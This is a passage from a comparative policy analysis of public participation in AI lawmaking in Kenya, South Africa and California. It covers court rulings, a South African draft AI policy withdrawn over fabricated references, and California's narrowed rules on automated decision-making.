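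The committee recommended dropping the whole bill, which was also not what the critics had asked for. In April Ngugi wanted the committee to fix the record-keeping offence and remove the overlap between the new Commissioner, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator. He thought the provisions on deepfakes were worth keeping, with an election approaching. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) suggested that the bill deals with harm to individuals but overlooks how AI affects Kenya as a whole. That complaint is a reason to write a broader law, and the committee's reported reasons do not address it.

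The preference for a policy may also predate the consultation. Parliament of Kenya's *Senate Debates* (2026) shows that the Senate's business on 26 March, a week before the bill's first reading, included a notice of motion from Senator Karungo Thang'wa on promoting an AI and innovation policy. Thang'wa was absent, and the deputy speaker deferred the item. One senator's motion does not prove that the committee had made up its mind, but at least one senator was already proposing a policy before the committee invited comments, so the idea can't simply be credited to the public.

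Ngugi's October report describes fines set as a percentage of a company's annual turnover, and a separate AI Authority, but Parliament's digest mentions neither. The digest gives fixed maximum fines and describes only two bodies, the Commissioner's office and an advisory committee. A percentage of turnover could cost a large company far more than five million shillings, so it matters whether the committee was objecting to a penalty that was in the bill. Any mistake may be only the reporter's. A published response to submissions, with the committee's full reasons, would let people check.

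### A policy before a law

The government had already begun consulting on the policy that the committee wanted to wait for. On 28 July 2026 allAfrica reported that the ICT ministry had launched a "nationwide public participation exercise" on its Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. Comments closed on 4 August. The minister, William Kabogo, promised that "the voices of the people" would guide Kenya's approach to AI, and the ministry said it would use the feedback to refine the policy before finalising it.

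People could comment through the ministry's online platform or by email, using an official template. Both require internet access. The report mentions no public meetings, radio programmes or versions in local languages, the kind of outreach the Kiambu ruling had asked for. Anyone who learned of the exercise on the day of the report had a week to comment, though the platform may have opened earlier. That is very little time to read a national policy on several technologies, find the passages that affect one's work and write a useful comment.

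In principle, the policy stage is better for public participation than the bill stage, which is why Ghai wants ministries to consult first on a paper that sets out the alternatives. The public could then still say whether Kenya needs a new AI regulator or should give the existing data protection regulator more staff and powers, whereas comments on a bill tend to be about its clauses.

The July exercise did only part of this. A committee of stakeholders had prepared the draft before the public saw it, so its members had far more opportunity to shape the policy than anyone who filled in the template. A government can also keep consulting at the early stage indefinitely. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Kenyans could comment on a strategy, a bill and a policy, but none of the three has yet given anyone a new enforceable right against an AI system or placed a new duty on a company.

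As Ngugi noted in October, the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives Kenyans some protection while they wait for a policy, because it recognises automated decisions. But the bill would have required impact assessments before a system went into use, and a public register would have let people find out that a high-risk system existed. Waiting for a policy mostly harms people who don't know that a program is making decisions about them.

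### Four challenges outside the committee room

In February 2026 activists asked the High Court in Kerugoya, a town north-east of Nairobi, to halt high-risk AI and compel the government to produce a policy framework for AI. According to iAfrica, they argued that the lack of safeguards threatened fundamental rights including privacy and equality, and the court issued an order on 6 February. The court did not grant the interim orders the activists wanted, so high-risk systems stayed in use.

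The government published a draft policy for comment less than six months later. The petition may have hurried the ministry along, but the ministry also had the strategy to follow up, and at least one senator was pressing for a policy. Any influence the petition had came through litigation over rights, not through the duty to consult.

The second case concerned the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act of 2025. The government treats it as part of its response to AI, although it is not an AI law. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, counts the cybercrime amendments, the strategy and Nyamu's bill as three tracks that had converged. He reports that Raymond Omollo, the senior official for internal security, warned in a speech that people were using AI to manipulate opinion online ahead of the election. Critics feared that the state could use some of its new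 tools against the public.

The petitioners argued, among other things, that Parliament had not properly involved the public in the amendments. On 2 July 2026 the High Court struck down several provisions, including a power to block websites without a court order, because they were vague and overbroad. These faults concern the content of the provisions rather than how Parliament passed them. A finding that Parliament had failed to consult would have put the rest of the act at risk too, but the court removed only parts of it. The case is therefore weak evidence that a lack of participation can invalidate a technology law in Kenya.

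The petitioners may have gained more this way than by winning on participation. Parliament can pass the same words again if it loses a case over participation, but it has to write different ones if a court finds them too vague. In this case, ordinary rights protection did more to change the content of the law than a successful complaint about participation would necessarily have done.

Tech workers have also challenged the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which concerns outsourcing. They fear it would protect foreign technology companies from claims by local contractors' employees, including the data labellers who prepare the examples AI systems learn from. Most governments would not call this an AI rule, and a consultation on AI policy would probably not mention it. But for a data labeller, whom she can sue may matter more than anything in Nyamu's bill. An authority that invites comment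 only on laws with "artificial intelligence" in the title will miss many of the rules that affect people who work on AI.

The fourth challenge came from Parliament and concerned road transport. On 8 September 2026 the Senate annulled three sets of regulations on school transport, vehicle inspections and commercial vehicles, citing a lack of public participation, allAfrica reports. The Statutory Instruments Act allows the Senate to do this without a court case. The process took about three months from 10 June, when the regulations reached the Senate, while the litigation over the Finance Act 2023 took well over a year.

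This remedy could become important for AI. If a later law resembles Nyamu's bill, ministers will decide by regulation which systems count as high-risk, and senators could annul regulations made without consulting the public. This is less dependable than a lawsuit because it needs a majority of politicians willing to embarrass a minister, but a small company or a patients' group could ask for it without paying lawyers.

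The Senate also has a claim to be involved in any AI law that affects county governments, which run many health and farming services. Mzalendo's review of court cases, described by allAfrica, lists excluding the Senate and poor public participation as leading faults in recent legislation. In one ruling, the Supreme Court examined 23 acts and struck down three for inadequate Senate involvement. A court could therefore strike down a future AI law for leaving out the Senate, even after good public hearings.

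### Parliament's plan to sort submissions with AI

In November 2026 allAfrica reported that Parliament wanted an AI-powered portal to process public submissions on bills. Parliament also plans information centres where people could follow debates and read bills and committee reports. John Tanui, the ICT ministry's senior official, told a National Assembly committee that the centres could use the government's existing digital hubs, which would save the cost of new buildings.

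The portal would address a difficulty, since no committee could closely read everything people sent in about the Finance Bill 2026. Software could translate comments, remove duplicates and group the rest by clause. It might also help people Parliament rarely hears from, if they could submit recordings in their own language for it to transcribe.

The way the portal groups comments will affect whose points reach the committee. In a hypothetical case, a new AI bill draws 20,000 submissions. Six thousand are copies of a developers' association's letter about fines, and the software correctly groups them together. Another submission is from a nurse who has noticed that a diagnostic program makes more mistakes with images from the older scanners that rural clinics use. The software files her comment under "healthcare, general concerns" with 800 others, most of which say that AI in hospitals is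 dangerous. The committee replies to each group, answering the developers in detail and telling the healthcare group that the bill already requires risk assessments. The nurse's submission is on file, but the committee hasn't considered her point about the scanners.

Her comment is like the one about local shops that changed the plan in Denver. A system that ranks concerns by how often people raise them will tend to put such comments near the bottom. Its designers could instruct it to look for unusual facts as well as common opinions, and staff could read a random sample from each group to see what it had missed. These checks would be worthwhile because the language model in the DOCKET study made a fair number of mistakes when it matched comments to rules.

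The portal could also affect court cases, where extensive records of consultation tend to help the state. Software could produce a well-organised report on 100,000 submissions within hours, with a one-paragraph reply to each group of submissions, even if no committee member had thought about them. A judge who accepted that report as proof of consideration would make it easier for the state to consult people only as a formality. If Parliament let people see which group their submissions were put in and how the committee replied, they could at least challenge the sorting while the bill was still open.

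### The five questions about Kenya's AI rules

The invitations to comment on the bill and the policy mainly suited people who follow Parliament or the ministry and can write a formal submission. The stakeholders who drafted the policy had the best access. Nyamu's bill would have built some of this unequal access into the regulator. Its advisory committee, as described in the digest, has one seat for civil society and several for officials and experts, but none reserved for workers, consumers or companies.

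The decision on the bill was more open than most in Kenyan lawmaking. The bill came from an individual senator, and the committee was prepared to recommend abandoning it, which it could hardly have done with an annual finance bill. The policy's direction was probably less open, since the ministry already had a complete draft when it asked for comments.

*What changed, and for whom?* So far, no changes to the bill's wording have been made public. If the Senate follows its committee's recommendation, start-ups will avoid the cost of compliance, and people who face automated decisions will get stronger rights to an explanation and human review later or not at all. Those who wanted smaller corrections to the bill will not get the law they asked for either.

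The committee's policy reasons are known in outline, and people can argue with them. But they do not show why an individual submitter's proposal failed. The Supreme Court has held that Parliament has no constitutional duty to explain this to each submitter, and its ruling does not settle how much the ICT ministry must explain to people who commented on the draft policy.

The answer to the fifth question depends on whether someone opposes an AI law or wants one. A company that opposes a future AI law can ask a court to void it because Parliament gave too little notice. A borrower who asked the committee to keep the right to human review and was ignored has no comparable remedy if the Senate drops the bill, because there will be no law for a court to void. She would have to argue, as the activists in Kerugoya did, that the lack of a law violates her rights.

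## South Africa: the reasonableness test and the draft AI policy

South Africa's Constitutional Court first struck down laws for lack of public involvement in 2006, and Kenyan judges later borrowed from its reasoning. What Parliament has since done with the laws the court sent back is about the closest thing available to an experiment on whether a second hearing changes a law. The government also began consulting the public on a draft AI policy, but withdrew the draft after 16 days.

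Section 59 of the constitution requires the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, to "facilitate public involvement" in its work. Sections 72 and 118 place nearly the same duty on the upper house and the nine provincial legislatures. The upper house is the National Council of Provinces, whose delegates vote on many bills as their provinces instruct. None of these sections specifies a method for involving the public.

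### A reasonable chance to be heard

The Constitutional Court of South Africa worked out what the duty to involve the public requires in *Doctors for Life International versus The Speaker of the National Assembly* (2006). Doctors for Life, an association of medical professionals, sued over four health laws. It accepted that the National Assembly had consulted properly, but the upper house had neither held hearings nor invited written comments. One of the laws allowed registered nurses who were not midwives to perform abortions. Another set up a council to regulate traditional healers, who numbered about 200,000 by the health minister's estimate.

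The upper house had told interested groups that the provinces would hold hearings on these two bills. Most provinces held none, and several complained that they had too little time. Gauteng gave healers' representatives at most a day's notice of a committee meeting, and one of them protested that she had heard about it only that morning. Northern Cape held a hearing on the healers' bill after telling its delegates how to vote.

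A majority of the judges held that a legislature may choose how to involve the public as long as it acts reasonably. To decide whether it did, a court considers how important the law is, how heavily it affects people, whether it is urgent, how much time and money consultation would take, and what the legislature thought appropriate. Legislators must give people a meaningful opportunity to take part and help them use it, for instance through workshops and radio programmes. The opportunity must come while public input can still affect the decision, so Northern Cape's hearing did not count.

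The laws on abortion and healers failed the test, largely because the upper house had thought hearings necessary but then kept to a timetable that prevented them. A law on dental technicians survived, partly because nobody had commented when the government first published it. The court dismissed the challenge to the fourth law because Doctors for Life had brought it too early.

The judges also said they would consider a challenge only from someone who had tried to be heard, had been refused and had come to court promptly. This partly addresses Ghai's worry that in Kenya an opponent of a bill may do better to skip the hearings and challenge the law afterwards.

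### The dissent and the suspended order

Justice Yacoob, dissenting, pointed out that the constitution details the steps for passing a bill and that hearing the public is not one of them. He thought judges should need much clearer words before voiding a law that elected representatives had passed. In his view, to "facilitate" involvement meant making it easier over the long term, which could include teaching people English.

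Justice Van der Westhuizen agreed with him and raised a more practical objection. He argued that the parliamentary majority would mostly get its way, so a legislature could satisfy the court by holding hearings mechanically or by avoiding any promise to hold them. Participation would then be "quite cosmetic and empty". The court's majority replied that public involvement is a required part of making law, and that it matters most to people who have little money or influence between elections.

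Even within the majority, Justice Sachs was wary of striking down a whole law for a minor breach, which he compared to using a steamroller to crack a nut. The court declared the two acts invalid but suspended the declaration for 18 months, because people had already begun to arrange their affairs under the acts. This remedy, called suspended invalidity, keeps a law in force for a fixed period while the legislature repairs the fault, in this case by passing the law again with proper participation. If the legislature does nothing, the law ceases to have effect when the period ends.

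### Land claims in less than a month

The next case tested whether a legislature could satisfy the court just by holding hearings. A 1994 law let people dispossessed by colonial and apartheid governments claim land or compensation until the end of 1998. People filed about 80,000 claims, and many were still unresolved in 2014, when Parliament reopened the process to new claimants. Groups representing earlier claimants feared that new claims to the same land would further delay theirs.

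The National Assembly spent three months touring the provinces and, by its own count, addressed 14,000 people. The upper house then allowed less than a month for the rest of the process. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Land Access Movement of South Africa and Others v Chairperson* (2016), provinces had three to five days to announce their hearings. From the first hearing, they had eight days to hear people, consider their views and instruct their delegates. The only reason the upper house gave for the hurry was that Parliament's term was ending, but its rules allowed it to revive a lapsed bill after the election. The court unanimously called the timetable "inherently unreasonable".

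The hearings were uneven. Northern Cape, the largest province by area, advertised a single hearing within one of its 27 municipalities, partly by loudhailer, although some residents of the province lived at least 900 kilometres away. In Eastern Cape, legislators did not turn up to one of their own hearings.

Public comments also had little chance of reaching the legislators who voted. The upper house's committee ruled that provinces did not have to share reports of their hearings. It did not consider the proposals from Limpopo and Northern Cape, and it voted down every amendment from KwaZulu-Natal without first letting the province's delegate consult the provincial legislature.

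In Kenya, extensive records of consultation have tended to help the state. In this South African case, Parliament lost even though it could give attendance figures for most of the hearings, often in the hundreds. Van der Westhuizen had feared that mechanical hearings would be enough, but the court looked at whether people had time to prepare and whether their views were passed on beyond the hearings.

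The land groups had asked for another suspended order, but the court thought that would let new claims pile up, so it struck the act down immediately. The new claims that people had already lodged remained valid. There were at least 75,000 of them by the time the land groups prepared their court papers. Officials could not process these claims until they had dealt with all the old ones or Parliament had passed a new law. If Parliament did not act within 24 months, the chief land claims commissioner had to return to court for further orders.

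Speakers at several hearings had asked for the old claims to come first, and the court's freeze had roughly that effect. The judges chose it as a fair way to manage the gap, but did not decide that the speakers were right. The freeze hurt people who had missed the 1998 deadline and had not yet lodged a new claim, because they could no longer lodge one.

### Hearings that ran for years

The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Mogale and Others v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2023) concerned the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act of 2019. The Act affects millions of people, including those in the former Bantustans, the territories that apartheid governments set aside for black South Africans. The National Assembly held meetings in all nine provinces between February 2016 and August 2017, and the provincial legislatures held theirs from April to August 2018, so haste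 could not explain why public participation failed.

Rural activists had warned the National Assembly's committee that they would sue if the hearings were not meaningful, and monitors they sent recorded similar deficiencies in both rounds. The court unanimously found that Parliament had failed in its duty. Daily Maverick's *‘Great sense of optimism’ for Parliament’s journey to recovery, says Speaker* (2023) quotes the judges as saying that lawmakers need not change their minds after hearing the public but must be willing to. That roughly distinguishes consultation from box-ticking, although willingness is much harder to prove than a short notice period.

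While considering the bill, Parliament added a requirement to consult communities, according to *What happens when government fails to listen to rural voices*, an analysis by the Dullah Omar Institute, a South African law institute. Activists still expected some traditional leaders to keep selling and leasing community land without consent. So a process that breaches the duty to involve the public can still produce a concession, though people may reasonably think it too small.

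The court suspended the act's invalidity for 24 months, until the end of May 2025.

### What Parliament did with its second chance

Parliament passed both health laws again, as the Traditional Health Practitioners Act 22 of 2007 and the Choice on Termination of Pregnancy Amendment Act 1 of 2008. Details may have changed, but the main purposes were still to create a council to regulate healers and to widen access to abortion services, much as the dissenters would have expected. Although Doctors for Life had won its case on the abortion law, nurses still gained the power to perform abortions.

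Parliament had not passed a new version of the land law by the deadline. Polity's *Speaker of the National Assembly and Another v Land Access Movement* (2019) reports that in March 2019, more than two and a half years after the judgment, the court ruled on Parliament's request to extend the freeze on new claims. There was therefore no second version to compare with the first, and the people whose claims were frozen had waited longer for an answer without getting a better law.

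Parliament also missed the deadline in Mogale, as the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs v Speaker* explains. At first the minister did not know whether his department or Parliament was supposed to write the new bill. In February 2024 the deputy president told ministers to submit no new legislation until after that year's election, except for a list of priority bills that did not include this one. The department published a draft only in November 2024, after lawyers advised that it had to invite comments before going to Parliament. Members of the public objected that the 30-day comment period was too short, and the minister extended it to three months.

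The judges saw an apparent "lack of political motivation" in this, but they extended the suspension to 29 May 2027. Without the extension, Khoi-San communities would have lost the only law that recognised their leaders. Even the activists who had won the case reluctantly supported it. By May 2027, the act will have stayed in force for four years after the court found that Parliament had made it without properly involving the public.

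Of the four laws, two were re-enacted with the same purpose, one missed its deadline and one is still unfinished. The sample is small, and the government badly wanted the health laws, but there is little evidence here that a court-ordered second hearing changes the main content of a law. The clearer effect was delay, and who benefited depended on the judges' interim order. Older land claimants gained, while rural activists had to ask the court to keep in force an act they opposed.

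### An AI policy with invented sources

The Cabinet approved a Draft National AI Policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. People had until 10 June to comment, far longer than the week or so Kenya appears to have allowed for its own draft. The deputy president had said the policy would set national priorities and strategies for sectors such as manufacturing, energy and transport.

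Journalists at the South African news outlet News24 found that several academic journals in the draft policy's reference list did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). An AI system had apparently made them up. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, ordered an internal inquiry, which confirmed that some sources were fictitious. He withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reports that he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility.

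The Cabinet agreed to the withdrawal on 5 June, and the formal notice appeared on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. Malatsi later gave a fuller account. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from the minister's admission that nobody had checked the references.

Nothing had replaced the draft by December 2026. In September, Malatsi promised a new one by March 2027 (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). In October, it emerged that the public would not see the text until the Cabinet had approved it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

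Publishing the draft made a difference. The Cabinet had approved it without catching the false references, and the minister gave their discovery as his reason for withdrawing it. This links outside scrutiny to a government decision more directly than anything in Kenya's AI consultations. But the scrutiny came from reporters checking the bibliography, which they could have done even if the government had published the draft without asking for comments.

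Correcting an error also doesn't necessarily change what a policy does. Suppose a draft recommends a voluntary code for companies that use AI in hiring, and cites an invented article as evidence that such codes work. An official could delete the citation and keep the code, or she could look for real evidence, find that companies ignore such codes, and recommend a binding rule instead. Only the second response changes the policy. Until the government publishes the new draft, nobody outside it can tell which kind of revision it is making.

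The withdrawal may have disadvantaged people who had opinions about the policy itself. It cut 45 days from their time to comment and left officials to rewrite the text in private.

### Whether the duty reaches a ministry

Kenya's Article 10 binds anyone who makes public policy, but sections 59, 72 and 118 of South Africa's constitution name only legislatures. The reasonableness test therefore does not cover a minister who drafts, withdraws or rewrites an AI policy. Section 195 says the public "must be encouraged to participate in policy-making", but the court did not base any of the three rulings on it.

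Parliament could bring AI within the test by passing a law. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that members of Parliament's communications committee were considering a dedicated AI act in November. The officials rewriting the policy had just told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it. If an AI bill follows, both houses will have to give people a reasonable chance to shape it. By then, however, the policy may have settled the main choices, such as whether to set up a new regulator, without officials having had any enforceable duty to consult.

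### The five questions in South Africa

The court gives weight to who was heard, but even well-advertised hearings can favour powerful people. For the land bill, Limpopo ran radio advertisements in six languages and paid for transport. But 10 of the 15 people it allowed to speak were traditional leaders who supported the bill, and staff sent people with complaints about outstanding claims to a table outside. Journalists were the only outsiders known to have changed anything about the AI policy.

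South African law is strongest on whether the decision is still open, because a hearing held too late to affect the outcome does not count. But the upper house had decided to finish the land bill before the election, and the later ruling could not give people back the time they had needed in 2014.

Most of the changes that can be traced to the public are small or procedural, such as the longer comment period on the leadership bill. The whole AI draft was withdrawn, but because of problems with its references, so neither workers nor companies can yet say whether they gained or lost from the withdrawal.

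The 2006 test does not require a legislature to give reasons. A legislature that ignores proposals altogether risks losing in court, as happened over land claims, but one that considers and rejects them need not explain its decision to each person. Malatsi gave a reason for withdrawing the AI draft, but commenters could not learn from it what he thought of their proposals.

When Parliament ignores its duty to involve the public, a court can declare the resulting law invalid, although the judges may leave it in force for years. People can't use that remedy if the communications ministry ignores them in its next consultation on AI. They would have to make the same argument again if Parliament takes up a bill.

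## California's rules on automated decisions: comments an agency must answer

A California agency that proposes a rule must explain in writing how it responded to every objection and recommendation about it, whereas the parliaments of Kenya and South Africa have no constitutional duty to explain why they rejected the public's proposals. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) did this in 2025 for its rules on automated decisions, which give people some rights when software decides whether they get a job, a loan or a home. By then it had narrowed the rules so much that about 90 percent of the businesses it first expected to cover no longer had to comply.

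### Notice and comment, step by step

A US federal agency starts the notice-and-comment procedure by publishing its proposal and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. People typically have 30 to 60 days to comment, and the agency must publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. It can change the proposal without inviting comments again if the new text is a "logical outgrowth" of the old one. Kenya's Supreme Court treated late amendments to the Finance Act similarly.

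The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't expressly require agencies to answer comments, but judges have inferred that duty because an agency that doesn't answer a serious objection can't show that it considered it. Federal agencies therefore respond to significant comments, roughly those that would call for a different rule if they were correct. If an agency leaves such a comment unanswered, someone the rule harms can sue, and a court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that when judges do look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct.

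California's procedure law is stricter. People get at least 45 days to comment and can insist on a hearing. If the agency makes substantial changes related to its proposal, it must publish them for at least another 15 days. It must also write a final statement of reasons that summarises each objection or recommendation and explains how the agency accommodated it or why it made no change. The agency may group comments that make the same point, much as Waiganjo thinks Kenya's Parliament may answer comments by theme.

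A separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, reviews the file before the rule takes effect and can send the rule back to the agency, for example because the text is unclear or the agency lacked authority. After that, a court can still declare the rule invalid if the agency substantially failed to follow the procedure.

California agencies must answer any specific objection to a proposed rule. Federal agencies must answer only significant comments, so a federal commenter who gets no answer has to persuade a judge that the comment was significant. Neither duty applies when an agency asks for comments without proposing a rule, as in the federal request for comment on open model weights.

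### Two and a half years of drafts

California's legislature passed a privacy law in 2018. Two years later voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that strengthened the law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The law requires the agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making and to find out how businesses use it.

The agency consulted the public well before it had to. According to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, it took preliminary comments in February and March 2023 and held three public sessions in May 2024, with fact sheets in English and Spanish. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track you* (2025) reports that, according to the agency's then director, businesses and their associations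 sent 90 percent of the comments it received before those sessions.

The formal process began on 22 November 2024. The agency held two online hearings and extended the comment deadline to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires.

On the last day, 18 state legislators argued in a letter (California Legislature, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations*, 2025) that the agency had no authority to regulate AI and should scale the rules back. They also cited the agency's estimates of $3.5 billion in first-year costs and 98,000 initial job losses, but these figures covered a whole package of rules, including annual cybersecurity audits. The legislators left out the agency's forecast that the package would create 233,000 jobs in its tenth year.

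The letter's lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber, which declined to say whether it had played a role, had also sent the agency its own comment. The legislators may well have agreed with everything in the letter, but the agency received the Chamber's case twice, the second time from legislators who could vote to change the agency's powers.

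The board began to scale back the rules on 4 April, when it narrowed key definitions and dropped restrictions on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reports that board member Alastair Mactaggart warned the original rules would get the agency "sued repeatedly and by many parties". On 15 April nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups urged the board not to give way. They reminded it that voters had ordered the rulemaking, in an open letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025).

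About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom took the other side. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes his letter, in which he told the agency that it could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He added that his office had been raising its concerns with agency staff "over the last year".

The board approved the narrower text unanimously on 1 May, took comments on it until 2 June and adopted it 5–0 on 24 July. The Office of Administrative Law approved it in September. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). As of December 2026, nobody knows how well that part works.

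### What the agency dropped

The earliest draft, from late 2023, covered any system that used computation even to "facilitate human decisionmaking", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The formal draft was already slightly narrower. The table compares the formal draft's definition, from CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), with the final one, as the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes it. Both definitions apply only to technology that processes personal information.

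| | Formal draft, November 2024 | Final rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology does | Uses computation "to execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | Uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" |
| What "substantially" means | The output is "a key factor in a human's decisionmaking" | The business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement" |
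| Effect of a human reviewer | The rules can apply even if a person makes the final decision | The rules don't apply if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview mainly by score. The draft rule covered this software. Under the final rule, the chain is exempt if the recruiter understands the score, weighs it against the rest of the application and can overrule it, even if she almost never does. If she accepts the software's rejections without reviewing them, the chain must tell applicants about the software and explain the result to those who ask. The chain can still refuse to let applicants opt out if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

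The agency also removed several other provisions:

- decisions about insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services
- decisions about how to allocate work to independent contractors, which would have helped gig workers
- targeted advertising based on people's online behaviour
- the profiling of people in public places such as shops and parks
- separate notice and opt-out rights when a business trains such technology on personal data
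- a notice to people after an adverse decision
- a duty to tell people whose privacy requests a business had refused that they could complain to the authorities
- every use of the term "artificial intelligence"

The last of these matters least, because the rules still apply to AI that makes a covered decision. The agency also kept the requirement that a business assess the risks when it systematically observes workers, students or job applicants and uses the data to profile them automatically.

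The agency estimates that the changes cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that only 5,233 firms will have to follow the rules on automated decisions. The estimated ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of that drop came from correcting an assumption about the cost of cybersecurity audits rather than from concessions.

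### Following a change back to a commenter

The duty to answer comments makes influence somewhat easier to trace here than in Kenya. For an earlier set of rules, CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* (2023) listed commenters by name beside the number of each response. The 2025 responses give comment numbers instead of names, so readers have to look up who wrote each comment.

The largest change was a narrower definition of automated decision-making. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA writes that it made this change in response to comments asking it to align more closely with other jurisdictions. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, had asked it to amend the "substantially facilitate" standard. The Chamber and the 18 legislators had complained of overreach. Another commenter, in a submission that the CPPA published, argued that nobody would call it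 automated decision-making when a person at a business chooses a plumber after consulting a review website's algorithm. Because so many commenters made similar requests, the change can't be credited to any one of them alone.

The closest match between a comment's wording and the rule's came in the second round. Several commenters feared that the text could cover profiling that didn't decide anything, and one suggestion was to limit it to profiling "that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency replied in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* that the text was already clear, but it added almost exactly those words. A method that counts borrowed wording, such as DOCKET's, would record this as a success for the commenters, even though the agency's account implies that the rule's meaning didn't change.

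Comments led to gains for consumers too. Businesses must now explain how they will make a decision about someone who opts out of the automated process, so a loan applicant who wants a human to consider her application can find out beforehand what the alternative is. The agency also used comments to define the sensitive locations where automated profiling requires a risk assessment. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, welcomed a clarification that businesses must tell people the outcome of a decision if they ask, but called the "overall contraction in scope" disappointing.

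None of this shows that the written comments caused the board to narrow the rules. Newsom's public letter arrived after the narrowing had begun, but his office had been talking to staff for a year. Board members feared lawsuits. Two leaders whom observers saw as pro-consumer, including the board member who had led the drafting, had recently left. The agency's written answers cover only the comments in the file, so they leave out conversations like those between Newsom's office and staff.

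The agency was much less open to changes in the second round. It decided that no more substantive ones were needed and rejected complaints from both sides. Some commenters said that businesses could escape the rules by adding a token human reviewer, as they had under New York City's law on hiring software. The agency replied that a reviewer must actually analyse the output, "which includes devoting the necessary time and resources". This reply, written in 2025, didn't change the definition, but a rejected applicant can cite it if a company has one recruiter approving hundreds of rejections an hour.

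When the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) complained that the board had "seemingly ignored" both the governor and "some 400 pages of public comments". EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying" for weakening the rules. The Chamber has a point about the second round, but business groups had already won much of what they wanted in the first.

### Whose comments change US rules

Researchers have disagreed about whether business usually does this well. Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, read the comments on about ten proposed rules at three federal agencies. At the two agencies that regulated pollution and vehicle safety, businesses and their associations sent at least two-thirds of the comments on each rule, and sometimes all of them. Golden still found no undue business influence. The agencies mostly made small changes, and they tended to listen to supporters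 of a proposal more than to its opponents.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) used a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies changed final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Sending more letters does not easily fix this. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2020) studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. It found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to these campaigns than to other comments.

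The outcome in California fits Yackee and Yackee's findings better than Golden's, because the changes were large and favoured opponents of the draft. But businesses may comment most on rules that an agency already doubts. If so, business comments and changes to the rules would occur together without one causing the other. Fan and Yao's more recent comparison of environmental rules had a similar problem.

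### Delay and well-funded lawyers

Critics often object that requiring agencies to answer comments slows government down. Caputo's example is a recent federal revision of the limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change one number, had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement". Delays this long are a particular problem for AI rules.

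California's timetable suggests that the duty to answer comments isn't always the main cause of delay. The agency spent 21 months on preliminary work before it published the formal draft. Adoption took another eight months, including two rounds of comments. Much of the earlier time went on consultation and drafting that the formal procedure did not require. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee also looked for a general slowdown in federal rules made between 1950 and 1990, and concluded that it was less serious and less widespread than critics believed.

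The objection about lawyers is harder to dismiss, because a duty to answer specific objections favors people who can write them. A trade association's lawyer can identify a subsection, cite the statute and supply replacement wording, while a delivery driver may only be able to explain that an app cut her hours. The agency must consider both comments, but the driver's is unlikely to make a board member worry about a lawsuit. Caputo adds that litigation by affected parties has made the procedures more burdensome over time, so an agency has an incentive to write for the people most likely to sue.

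Abolishing the duty to answer comments would leave the private lobbying in place and remove the part of the process that outsiders can read. Without the duty, the governor's office could still have called agency staff for a year and the Chamber could still have written letters for legislators to sign, but consumer groups would have lost their right to an answer about token reviewers. It would make more sense to require the agency to publish a log of private contacts about a pending rule, and to require commenters to disclose who drafted their submissions. The public learned who had written the legislators' letter only because a reporter asked.

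### Comments written by AI

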